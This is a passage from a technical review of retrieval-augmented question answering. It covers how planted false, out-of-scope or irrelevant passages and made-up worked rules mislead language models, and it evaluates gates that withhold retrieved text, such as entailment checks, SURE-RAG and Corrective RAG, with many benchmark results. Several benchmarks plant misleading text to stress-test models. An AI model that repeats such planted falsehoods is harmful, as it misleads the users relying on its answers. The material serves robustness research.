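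Jeripity Venkata mistakenly writes in the discussion that GPT-5.5 followed the false text 94.6% of the time even for facts it was likely to know well. In the paper's results by popularity, the figure is 94.6% for the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% for the most-viewed.

The instruction to use internal knowledge had the largest effect. The percentages in the last column exclude replies that matched neither answer. When those are included, the models followed the document on 5% to 63% of the 100 questions. For GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, the instruction worked almost as well as removing the sentence would have. Llama and DeepSeek often followed the sentence anyway, so a designer who wants them to disregard a passage should remove it from the prompt.

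But an instruction to disregard the document is equivalent to a validation check that rejects every document. Every document in the experiment was false, so the results don't show how many right answers a model would miss by following the same instruction when the document was correct, or how often a model that had answered first would reject a valid correction.

### True text about the wrong year, place or person

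A passage can mislead without being false, as the Gerhardt biography did in the soap-opera example. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared false text with text that is true but out of scope, meaning that it is about a different time, place or person from the one in the question. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short texts. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997:

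- The gold text gives the correct rate for that date, $4.25.
- The false text gives $5.15 for that date.
- The out-of-scope text gives $5.15 for January 1, 1998, which is true.

The false and out-of-scope texts support the same wrong option, so the researchers could compare their effects on identical questions. The other options are the right answer, two more wrong ones and "Insufficient information". The questions came from minimum-wage records and two older datasets, one about facts that depend on time or place and one about people and places that share a name. Human annotators checked 150 of the finished items and confirmed a problem in one.

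Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly with no text (388 to 512 per model), so every reply below that isn't correct is to a question the model could answer without any text. The rows with a gold text also exclude the very few questions that a model got wrong with the gold text alone.

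| Text in the prompt | Right | Chose the planted wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope text alone | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False text alone | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| Out-of-scope and gold, both orders | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| False and gold, both orders | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| False and gold, gold first | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| False and gold, false first | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |

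OLMo-2-13B raises the out-of-scope average a good deal. The out-of-scope text misled it 72.8% of the time, almost as often as the false text did. The other five models were misled 16.4% to 26.1% of the time, with an average of 20.6%.

Lucky guesses also inflate the figures. With five options, a model can pick the right answer by chance, and it is then likely to switch if a text suggests another. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and kept only questions that a model got right in all three arrangements. Out-of-scope text misled the models on 17.6% of these, and false text on 57.9%. Excluding OLMo, the out-of-scope figure was 9.5%. So a model that consistently gets a question right usually keeps its answer when the text concerns another year or place, but changes it more often than not when the text is false.

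The kind of mismatch may also matter. Out-of-scope text misled the models on 73.6% of the questions about people and places that share a name, but on 7.6% of the location-dependent questions from the older dataset. The two groups of questions also differ in source and wording, so the mismatch may not fully explain the gap. The higher figure fits the Gerhardt example, where the confusion was also over a shared name.

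When the gold text was also in the prompt, out-of-scope text did almost no harm. A model that sees the rates for both 1997 and 1998 can pick the one it needs, but a false text contradicts the gold text, so the model has to choose between them.

The models tended to choose the text that came first. The false text misled Qwen3-14B 0.4% of the time when it came second and 51.5% of the time when it came first. A search system normally lists its highest-ranked passage first, so a false passage that matches the question well could take the more influential position. The preference for the first text may not carry over to other prompts. Wang and colleagues placed the texts after the question, so the first text was also the one nearest to it, and some of the models Xie and colleagues tested favoured the last passage.

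### Noticing the mismatch

A model might follow out-of-scope text because it fails to detect that the text is about something else. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each text applied to the time, place and person in the question, regardless of whether it was true. The models classified every gold text as applying, but they classified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts as not applying, although each one explicitly gives its date, place or subject. Gemma-3-12B classified 194 of 200 out-of-scope texts correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B only 65.

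Used as a filter, this check would withhold most of the out-of-scope text and none of the gold text. But it would let through the 96% of false text that the models judged to apply. Those judgements were correct, since the false texts are about the right date and place.

Models sometimes used a text even after recognising that it didn't apply. On questions where a model had correctly judged that the out-of-scope text didn't apply, it still chose the planted answer 20.3% of the time when answering in a separate request. A gate would prevent these errors by withholding any text it judged not to apply from the answering model.

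As an alternative to a gate, Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the models to answer only from text that applies to the exact question, not to correct the text from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable text is missing or contradictory. When the models received only out-of-scope text, this instruction cut the share of planted answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but it also raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9% and cut right answers from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models had known all of the right answers, so a gate that withheld the text and let the models answer alone would have kept them.

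The instruction also lowered accuracy when the prompt included the gold text. With only the gold text, accuracy on all 959 questions fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, and wrong answers rose from about 1% to about 8%. With a false text beside the gold one, right answers fell from 77.1% to 42.3%, but the models chose the planted answer less often (12.6% instead of 21.0%) and gave fewer wrong answers overall. In medicine or law, a user may well prefer the resulting abstentions to wrong answers.

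### Passages that don't help at all

Older models were bad at ignoring text that had nothing to do with the question. Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions for which it had a firm answer of its own, and gave it a search result that didn't concern the subject of the question. It gave its own answer only 9.8% of the time, took an answer from the irrelevant passage 18.2% of the time and otherwise replied that it was uncertain. Llama2-7B took its answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. Xie and colleagues wanted models to decline in this situation, so they counted ChatGPT's uncertainty as a success. But in a system that can fall back on answering without retrieved text, most of those replies would be lost answers.

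Newer models cope better. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles, gave eight models the five documents a search engine ranked highest, and encouraged the models to say when they didn't know. The models often declined to answer when the search missed at least one gold document. GPT-5 declined 26.5% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the search succeeded, while its rate of wrong answers rose only from 15.5% to 18.1%.

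When the search failed, the rate of wrong answers rose for six of the eight models, including from 22.4% to 31.0% for GPT-4.1. The conclusion by Do and colleagues that a failed search does not make these models produce more false answers is therefore too favorable.

After a failed search, the models still correctly answered between 68.2% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 90.0% (gpt-oss-120b) of the questions they had answered correctly without documents, and GPT-5 answered 87.9%. These results matter most for a gate, which could have recovered the rest. Do and colleagues also suggest that models discard obviously unhelpful documents, but they offer this to explain results on questions with a false premise, such as one that puts a fossil in the wrong country.

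After searches that counted as failures, the models still correctly answered between 40.2% and 54.2% of the questions they could not answer alone. Some of the other documents evidently contained the answer or helped the model work it out. Withholding everything after a failed search would lose those correct answers.

GPT-5 answered about 39% of the ordinary questions correctly without documents. If it did equally well without documents on the questions where the search failed, then by a rough calculation, a gate that withheld all five documents would recover about 5 right answers and lose about 33 for every 100 such questions. *Sufficient Context*, discussed in the previous section, similarly warned that text can fail a validity check and still help.

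### Worked examples of a false rule

The strongest models available in 2026 are still easy to mislead with a made-up rule and worked examples that follow it. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 problems in subjects such as physics, statistics and history. Each prompt presents such a rule with several examples, then asks a question about the real world.

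In one problem, the user claims to have found that force equals mass times final velocity, divided by time, and works through three examples. The question is about a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct force depends on the change in velocity and is 8 newtons, but the made-up rule gives 24 newtons.

Li and colleagues considered only replies that gave either the real answer or the made-up rule's answer, and report the percentage that gave the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 55.1%. Kimi K3 scored 44.8%, Qwen3.8-Max 42.4%, GLM-5.3 40.7%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 37.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%.

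A low score here is weak evidence of how a model handles a false news story or encyclopaedia entry. In tests on the Qwen3 models, removing the worked examples raised the score by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing only the statement that introduced the rule raised it by 7.5. Models learn to continue a pattern that a user demonstrates, which is usually what the user wants. Most retrieved passages contain no such pattern, so the result is more relevant to a system that retrieves solved problems or sample code, where one wrong method may appear in several examples.

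### Where a gate has most to do

A gate could recover the most accuracy when the retrieved text is false but about the right subject, particularly when no correct passage accompanies it. In MisleadQA, the six models answered an average of 47.9% of all 959 questions correctly with no text. By the net-effect formula, withholding an out-of-scope text shown alone could raise accuracy on the whole set by at most about 20 points, and withholding a false text shown alone could raise it by at most about 39. These are upper limits because the texts may also have led to some right answers on questions the models couldn't answer alone.

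Withholding a gold text would lower accuracy even more. The models answered 98.7% of the questions correctly with the gold text, so each false rejection loses about 51 points. By the threshold rule from the previous section, a gate should show a text that is either gold or false if it has more than about a 43% chance of being gold. If the text is either gold or out of scope, the cut-off is about 29%. Both cut-offs are below 50%, so on these questions a gate should not withhold a text that is as likely to be right as wrong.

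If the search has also found a correct passage, the best action depends on what is wrong with the misleading one. Removing an out-of-scope passage would recover barely 1% of the answers that the models knew, which hardly justifies the risk of removing the correct passage by mistake. Removing a false passage would recover about 23%, but the gate would have to keep the correct passage, because the models could answer some questions only with its help.

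The most damaging text is also hard to detect, because a false statement about the right subject passes checks of relevance, scope and support. A model that followed the false text even though it could answer correctly without it may also be unreliable at checking whether the text is true.

These numbers may differ in real retrieval, partly because the planted texts are so short. A real article may mention its date once, several paragraphs before the relevant sentence, so Wang and colleagues expect out-of-scope text to do more harm in practice than in their test. Length could make false text less harmful, because a long article gives a model more chances to notice something wrong, as ChatGPT apparently did with the Washington Monument. But a long article can also surround the false claim with convincing detail.

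The multiple-choice format lists the right answer among the options, which may help the model draw on what it learned in training. It also prevents the model from replying that the text seems to be about another year, or that two sources disagree. Wang and colleagues allowed only a single letter as the answer and switched off the Qwen3 models' step-by-step reasoning, so their results may not hold for larger models that reason before they answer.

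When researchers plant the misleading text, they also set how often each fault occurs. In MisleadQA, every question has one false text and one out-of-scope text, whereas a search of a company's manuals might return many outdated pages and hardly any invented ones. A gate's net effect depends on that mixture and on how many good passages it rejects, so researchers can measure that effect only by running the gate on passages from a real search.

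## Withholding passages that do not support the answer: trials of the entailment test

In 2023, Yoran and colleagues ran the first clear trial with real search-engine passages of a gate that has a closed-book fall-back. Their language model, Llama-2-13B, is long out of date, but their gate is still the simplest version, and they published enough detail to show its drawbacks.

### Answering twice

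The gate acts after the model has answered, because it checks whether a passage supports one particular answer. It works as follows:

1. The language model answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it.
2. The system joins the question and the answer given with the passage into a single text, called the hypothesis. An example is "Q: Who is playing Jason on General Hospital? A: Jason Gerhardt".
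3. An entailment model reads the passage and estimates the probability that it implies the hypothesis.
4. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system gives the answer that used the passage. Otherwise it gives the closed-book answer.

The entailment model was BART-Large, which has 407 million parameters, about one thirty-second as many as Llama-2-13B. It was trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, with no special training for search results. The gate does not need access to the language model's weights, so a developer could use it with a commercial model, but every answer would have to be generated twice.

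Llama breaks a multi-hop question into smaller ones, searches for each and answers them in turn. If the entailment model rejects any intermediate answer or the final one, the system discards the whole chain and answers closed-book. Under this rule, an entailment model that accepted 80% of sound steps, and whose mistakes were independent, would accept only 51% of sound three-step chains.

### Scores with and without the gate

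Yoran and colleagues used five datasets. Natural Questions has single-step questions that people typed into Google. 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle have multi-step questions that spell out their steps, while StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that leave the steps unstated ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?"). Fermi asks for rough estimates, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given or received. The researchers took 500 questions from each dataset except Fermi, which has only 286, and Bamboogle, which has about 120.

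For each question or sub-question, they gave the model one of three passages from Google: the top result, a low-ranked result (ninth or tenth on average) or the top result for a different question. They also tried the top result from ColBERTv2, an open-source retriever that found less useful passages. The table gives scores out of 100, first without the gate and then with it. These scores come from a prompt whose worked examples contained no retrieved text. Of the four prompts tried, it had the best average when the model received Google's top result.

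| Dataset | Closed-book | Google, top | ColBERTv2, top | Google, low-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 → 38.4 | 34.6 → 34.8 | 30.2 → 29.8 | 28.2 → 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 → 39.9 | 42.2 → 36.2 | 33.0 → 32.2 | 27.0 → 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 → 55.9 | 50.0 → 48.6 | 41.4 → 47.4 | 39.5 → 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 → 65.6 | 61.6 → 66.0 | 60.4 → 65.6 | 58.4 → 65.6 |
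| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 → 28.2 | 25.9 → 27.3 | 24.0 → 27.7 | 22.1 → 27.7 |

With the gate, retrieval almost never hurt performance. The gated scores in the table are at most 0.4 points below the closed-book scores, whereas random passages without a gate lowered the Bamboogle score by 7.9 points. But the gate also removed much of the benefit of retrieval. Google's top result raised the 2WikiMQA score by 24.0 points without the gate and by only 7.9 with it. The gain fell from 20.6 to 8.5 points on Bamboogle and from 11.4 to 8.8 on Natural Questions.

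Averaged over the five datasets, the gate lowered the score from 50.9 to 45.6 with Google's top result and from 42.9 to 42.6 with ColBERTv2's. The drop was larger with Google, the better retriever, as the net-effect formula predicts.

The gate's benefit also depended on the prompt. With random passages, the gate raised the average score by 5.4 points under the prompt in the table and by 14.0 points under a prompt whose worked examples included both top-ranked and low-ranked passages. The gain was larger under the second prompt because that prompt made the ungated model much worse at ignoring random text. Yoran and colleagues used the second prompt for their main charts, which therefore overstate the gate's benefit for anyone already using the first, better prompt.

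### Protection by switching retrieval off

Many of the gated scores in the table are identical to the closed-book score because the gate withheld nearly every passage. On StrategyQA, the entailment probability for Google's top result was below one third on 96.2% of questions and above two thirds on only 0.2%. A passage about rhinoceroses, for example, is unlikely to state whether Schwarzenegger can lift one, so it rarely implies the answer "no" by itself. A developer could have had the same accuracy on StrategyQA without retrieving anything.

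On the other two datasets that Yoran and colleagues analysed this way, they compared the entailment probability with the improvement from retrieval:

| Dataset, Google's top result | Probability below ⅓ | Probability above ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.6% of questions; retrieval added 11 points | 54.6% of questions; retrieval added 11 points |
| 2WikiMQA | 83.0% of questions; retrieval added 12 points | 11.0% of questions; retrieval added 55 points |

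On Natural Questions, the probability did not predict whether the passage helped. Withholding the low-scoring third therefore lost an average gain of 11 points on those questions, or about 3.6 points overall, consistent with the drops of 2.6 to 4.2 points measured under the four prompts. On 2WikiMQA, the probability was informative, but the low-scoring group included so many questions, and they still gained so much from their passages, that withholding those passages lost most of the benefit.

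### Why it rejected useful passages

To find out what went wrong, Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases from each dataset (all there were for Natural Questions) in which the entailment probability was low but the passage had led the model to the right answer. In about half, the entailment model was wrong, and the passage did imply the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the answer or the chain of steps was right although the passage didn't imply it. The researchers attribute this partly to the model combining the passage with its internal knowledge. For instance, a passage might name Isabella of Bourbon's father without saying where he died, and the model might supply the place itself.

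A better entailment model would fix only the cases where the current one classifies a passage wrongly. When the language model supplies part of the answer itself, the passage alone doesn't imply the answer, so even a perfect entailment model would reject the passage, and the gate would lose a correct answer.

Entailment models also tend to err towards rejection. *InteGround* (2025) found that they were precise but very conservative about predicting entailment. Language models used as verifiers erred the other way, filling gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge. Giving a language model the entailment model's verdict made it more cautious but lowered its overall performance.

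For multi-hop questions, *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a checker that identifies what, if anything, is wrong with each reasoning step. The model should retract a step if the evidence contradicts it, search again if the evidence is about something else, and search for any missing link. A system that follows these instructions can keep the sound steps in a chain of reasoning.

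Ji and colleagues also describe how scoring can overstate the ability of such checkers. They had people label 181 steps from 82 questions, most of which the model had answered wrongly. Two of the checkers they compared flagged about 95% of all steps. These two scored 91.4 out of 100 for spotting wrongly answered questions but were no better than chance at telling sound steps from faulty ones. Similarly, a gate that rejects almost everything looks excellent in a test with random passages, and only a test with good passages shows how much useful evidence it withholds.

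### Training the model to ignore bad passages

Yoran and colleagues preferred another remedy, fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on questions paired with a mix of good and bad passages. They trained a separate model for each dataset, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, 500 from 2WikiMQA and 414 from StrategyQA. Each question or step came with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage, each equally often, and the model learned to give the right answer regardless. For the multi-hop datasets, an older OpenAI model wrote the intermediate steps, and the researchers removed chains of steps that missed known intermediate answers or led to different conclusions on repeated tries. Training took at most three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

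| Dataset | Google, top: gate | Google, top: fine-tuned | Random: gate | Random: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.4 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | 39.9 | 66.9 | 32.0 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 70.1 | 65.6 | 69.9 |

The fine-tuned model beat the gate on every dataset, with good passages and with random ones. On Natural Questions it also beat Llama-2-70B, a model five times its size, whose best score with any prompt was 42.4 with the entailment gate and 41.6 without it.

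Some of the improvement came from practice on the type of question rather than from learning to handle passages. A copy of Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on Natural Questions without passages scored 42.8 when given Google's top result, so training with passages accounts for only 2.9 of the 7.3 points by which the fine-tuned model beat the gate. Another copy, trained only with top-ranked passages, did as well on top-ranked passages (46.3) as the version trained on mixed passages, but worse on random ones (31.4). Including bad passages in training therefore made the model more resistant to them without clearly reducing its accuracy on top-ranked ones.

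The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers trained a model on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and tested it on Bamboogle with Google's top result, it scored 64.7, above the gate's 55.9 but below the 68.0 of the original model with neither gate nor training. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights.

### When the model copies a false answer

The entailment test can't catch a false answer that the model has copied faithfully from a false passage, and better entailment models can't fix this. Suppose the search returns the invented report that Jason Gerhardt has taken over the role of Jason, and the model answers "Jason Gerhardt". The hypothesis now repeats the report, so an accurate entailment model gives it a probability close to 1. The system keeps the false answer and discards "Steve Burton".

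Models often copy their wrong answers from the retrieved passage. Yoran and colleagues examined questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. When the passage was a low-ranked search result, it contained the wrong answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for random passages. Not all of these passages would pass the entailment test, since a passage can mention a name without implying that it answers the question. About a third of the apparent errors with low-ranked passages were paraphrases of the right answer or plausible answers to an ambiguous question.

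The results for Llama-2-70B confirm that the gate accepted some harmful passages. On Natural Questions, the model scored 38.4 closed-book, but between 34.2 and 36.2 with low-ranked passages and the gate, depending on the prompt. When the gate withholds a passage, the system gives exactly the closed-book answer, so the whole loss must come from passages the gate accepted. Yoran and colleagues' claim that the gate keeps retrieval from hurting therefore holds for their smaller model but not for Llama-2-70B.

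In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) directly measured copying in three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan replaced the right answer in a gold passage with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and mixed the edited passage with four that didn't contain the answer. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of those answers to misleading questions, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The models therefore repeated the error on about a quarter of the misleading questions, and an accurate entailment test would have approved nearly all of those answers.

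One way around the blind spot is to test the closed-book answer against the passages instead. In Setiawan's version, the system abstains if the model is at least 50% confident in its closed-book answer and an entailment model finds that any passage contradicts that answer. The invented report contradicts "Steve Burton", so this test would catch it. The test fails when the model's memory and the passage contain the same error, as might happen with a widespread misconception. A simpler version, which abstains when the closed-book answer and the answer based on the passages differ in wording, cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers.

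Testing the closed-book answer would have a worse drawback if the system also fell back on that answer. A passage that corrects an outdated belief also contradicts the closed-book answer, so the gate would withhold it and the system would repeat the outdated belief. Yoran and colleagues leave it unclear which answer they tested, because the hypothesis in their worked example contains "Steve Burton", the closed-book answer. Their results only make sense if they tested the answer given with the passage, because a gate that kept only passages that agreed with the closed-book answer could hardly have raised the Natural Questions score from 29.6 to 38.4.

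Real entailment models are also less accurate than this argument assumes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If a language model still gave the old value, it had answered from memory rather than from the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory, depending on the model. An entailment model did no better than chance at spotting these answers for any of the six language models tested, even though the edited passages no longer contained the value in the answer.

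For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the average entailment score was 0.329 for answers from memory and 0.214 for answers copied from the edited passages, although the cited passage contained the copied value in 96.5% of cases. With an average of 0.214, at most 43% of the copied answers can have reached 0.5, so a gate with that threshold would have stopped most of these planted errors. However, the entailment model could not detect that the values were false, and it would presumably have rejected true ones just as often. These answers were full sentences with citations, so the scores may be higher for the short answers that Yoran and colleagues tested.

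### Judging the passages as a set

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) improves the support test by checking whether a whole set of passages is sufficient for an answer, rather than whether a single passage implies it. The system labels the answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, and gives it only if it is supported.

An entailment-style model first compares the answer with each passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. SURE-RAG summarises these scores in several ways, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and how much the passages disagree. It uses several measures because the highest support score alone can hide the absence of a necessary second passage, while an average can let several neutral passages outweigh a clear refutation. A logistic regression classifier turns the measures into a label.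 To decide whether to answer, the system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the probability of support and compares the result with a threshold.

Qiu and colleagues tested it on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset. Some had all the necessary evidence, some lacked a step, some had only irrelevant text, and some paired good evidence with an altered answer. They scored the results by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the three labels.

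| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any passage | 0.59 |
| Word overlap alone | 0.61 |
| Average score over passages | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge (on a sample) | 0.73 |
| One model reading all passages together | 0.89 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.91 |

Reading the evidence as a set clearly helps, though a single model that reads all the passages at once does almost as well as SURE-RAG. The score of 0.91 probably overstates how well SURE-RAG works, because part of it came from retrieval scores that the researchers created when building the dataset. Replacing those with scores from an ordinary keyword search lowered the result to 0.83. Counting shared words did about as well as two of the entailment methods, so the examples contain some superficial clues to the correct answer.

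The labels were less useful for deciding when to answer. When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of questions with the highest scores, the evidence was inadequate for 16% of them, compared with 26% for averaging. When each method answered 70% of questions, the figure was about 55% for both. SURE-RAG also did poorly on HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, where its F1 score for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

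In the refuted examples, Qiu and colleagues altered the answer and left the evidence true. The test therefore never includes an answer copied from a false passage, which SURE-RAG would probably label as supported unless another passage contradicted it. The system also abstains where Yoran and colleagues' gate would fall back on the model's internal knowledge, so its scores don't measure how many correct answers that fallback would recover.

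### Closed-book fall-back on newer models

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the entailment test with a closed-book fall-back on a frontier model. The closest is *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026), which used two mid-sized models, Falcon-3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, its system chooses between an answer based on five retrieved passages and a closed-book answer.

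Dado and colleagues tried an entailment score much like the one Yoran and colleagues used. It is how strongly the passages imply the answer the model gives with them, minus how strongly they imply its closed-book answer, given without them. The score's correlation with the actual benefit of retrieval ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A model trained on 24,000 questions to compare the two answers and the passages reached 0.45 to 0.89. Dado and colleagues used only trained predictors to choose answers, so there is no accuracy figure for answers chosen by the entailment score.

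The next table gives the results for Falcon with passages from a keyword search, on 3,600 questions per dataset. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the scores are out of 100. One predictor compares the two finished answers, and the other, which takes less compute, uses Falcon's internal state before Falcon writes either answer.

| Dataset | Always closed-book | Always retrieval | Comparing both answers | Reading internal state | Oracle |
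|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.0 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| HotpotQA | 31.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| TriviaQA | 62.3 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 82.1 |

Unlike the 2023 gate, these predictors raised accuracy where retrieval was already helping, but by at most 2.4 points. Even the oracle, which always picks the better answer, gained 5.7 to 8.1 points. The improvements were generally smaller with a stronger retriever. On HotpotQA, the predictor that compares both answers scored 51.3 and 52.2 when the researchers trained it on each of two other measures of answer quality, slightly below the 52.5 from always using retrieval.

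Whether retrieval appears to help can depend on the measure. For Llama on Natural Questions with keyword search, closed-book answers scored higher than answers with retrieval on one automatic measure (0.44 to 0.33) but lower on two others. A developer who tuned a gate to the first measure would withhold far more passages than one who used the others.

The evidence on stronger models covers how often retrieval does harm, but not how many correct answers a gate would recover. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with between 5 and 100 documents from ordinary searches. For every model, the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the closed-book answer more than 75% of the time. This measure is lenient because a question that the model gets wrong both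 ways counts as a success. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly alone and scores 90% on the measure, retrieval has spoiled 10 of those 60 answers.

Cao and colleagues also tried a milder use of the closed-book answer, putting it in the prompt as a draft alongside the documents. Retrieval then did harm slightly less often, but the models also used the documents less. With the best number of documents for each model, the draft lowered accuracy for every model family except Claude. If GPT-5 had always kept its best answer across the different numbers and orders of documents, its accuracy would have risen by 8 points. A gate would probably gain less, because it chooses between only two answers and will sometimes choose wrongly.

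## Grading passages before answering: Corrective RAG and its reproduction

The entailment gate in the previous section checks a passage after the model has used it to write an answer. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) instead had a small model grade the passages before the language model read them. When every passage fails, their system, Corrective RAG, searches the web rather than asking the language model to answer alone, so its published gains don't isolate the effect of withholding passages. A 2026 reproduction comes closer to measuring that effect, because its model answered from internal knowledge after a rejection.

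### How Corrective RAG works

The grader is T5-large, a language model from Google with 770 million parameters. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it on nearly 13,000 questions from PopQA. Each PopQA question comes with the title of the Wikipedia article on its subject, which the researchers used to find a passage to label 1. They labelled other search results for the same question −1. After training, the grader gives any pair of question and passage a score between −1 and 1, and the system uses the scores as follows:

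1. The retriever fetches about ten passages, and the grader scores each one separately.
2. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold (0.59 on PopQA), the verdict is "correct". The system then refines the passages. It splits them into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip, drops those below −0.5 and joins the best five.
3. If every passage scores below a lower threshold (−0.99 on PopQA), the verdict is "incorrect", and the system discards them all. ChatGPT turns the question into keywords, so that "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". A Google search finds web pages, and the grader picks out the relevant paragraphs.
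4. In all other cases the verdict is "ambiguous", and the system combines the refined passages with the web results.
5. The language model answers from the resulting text.

The lowest possible score is −1, so with a threshold of −0.99 the system discards everything only when the grader rates all ten passages as almost certainly irrelevant. Yan and colleagues added the ambiguous verdict because an early version without it relied too heavily on the grader's accuracy.

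### What the original gains came from

Yan and colleagues tested the system on 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. They used two language models, Llama-2-7B and a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for Self-RAG, a method in which the model itself judges retrieved passages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

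| Text given to the model | Llama-2-7B | Self-RAG version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages (plain RAG) | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Retrieved passages and web results | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Refined passages for every question | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Web results for every question | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Refined passages and web results for every question | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| Corrective RAG, with rejected questions treated as ambiguous | 54.4 | 59.5 |
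| Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 59.8 |

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of withholding passages. In the full system, a rejection removes all the retrieved passages and leaves only web results. In the row above it, the model also gets the refined passages. Removing them raised accuracy by 0.5 points for one model and 0.3 for the other, or about seven and four questions out of 1,399. Yan and colleagues conclude that every action contributed, but differences this small could easily be chance.

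Refinement did much more. When the researchers gave the models whole passages instead of refined ones, accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both cases, to 49.8% and 54.2%. Refinement also withholds evidence, but it drops sentences rather than everything retrieved, so the model usually still has some. Refinement alone, applied to every question without web search, beat plain RAG by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

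Replacing the passages with web results on every question gave the lowest accuracy in the table. So wrongly rejecting a good passage can lower accuracy even when the system searches again. Answering without any passages would probably have been worse still, because Llama-2-7B answered only 14.7% of these questions correctly without retrieval, according to earlier results that Yan and colleagues quote.

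On three other datasets, Corrective RAG beat plain RAG by 2.8 to 36.6 points. The largest gain was on PubHealth, a set of true-or-false health claims, where plain RAG scored 39.0%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so part of that gain may have come from getting the model to give usable answers.

The T5 grader judged retrieval quality correctly 84.3% of the time on PopQA. ChatGPT was correct 58.0% of the time with a simple prompt, 62.4% when told to think step by step and 64.7% when shown four examples. The comparison favours the T5 grader, which was trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset. Its criterion may also have been easier to learn, because its labels depended on which article a passage came from, while ChatGPT had to decide whether a passage contained the exact information needed. The accuracy figures also don't separate false rejections from false acceptances,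 which can have very different consequences.

### The reproduction

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with free components. The rebuilt system uses the grader Yan and colleagues released, but its language model is Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and no special training for the task. The main version had no web search, so when the grader rejected every passage, Phi-3-mini answered from internal knowledge without seeing any of them.

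On 1,385 PopQA questions, the reproduction scored 54.4%, against 51.4% for plain RAG. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, it scored 85.2% against 84.8%, a difference of about five questions. Each figure comes from a single run. Yalavarthi warns that a gap of half a point is within the usual variation between runs, which could account for the entire ARC difference.

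The 3-point gain on PopQA is larger, but some of it may come from searching more text rather than from grading. Plain RAG used only the top search result, while the corrective version could choose the best strips from several. A fairer baseline would have given Phi-3-mini all the passages that the grader saw.

Yalavarthi also reports accuracy for each verdict:

| Grader's verdict | Questions | Accuracy |
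|---|---|---|
| Correct (at least one passage accepted) | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect (all passages rejected) | 252 | 36.1% |

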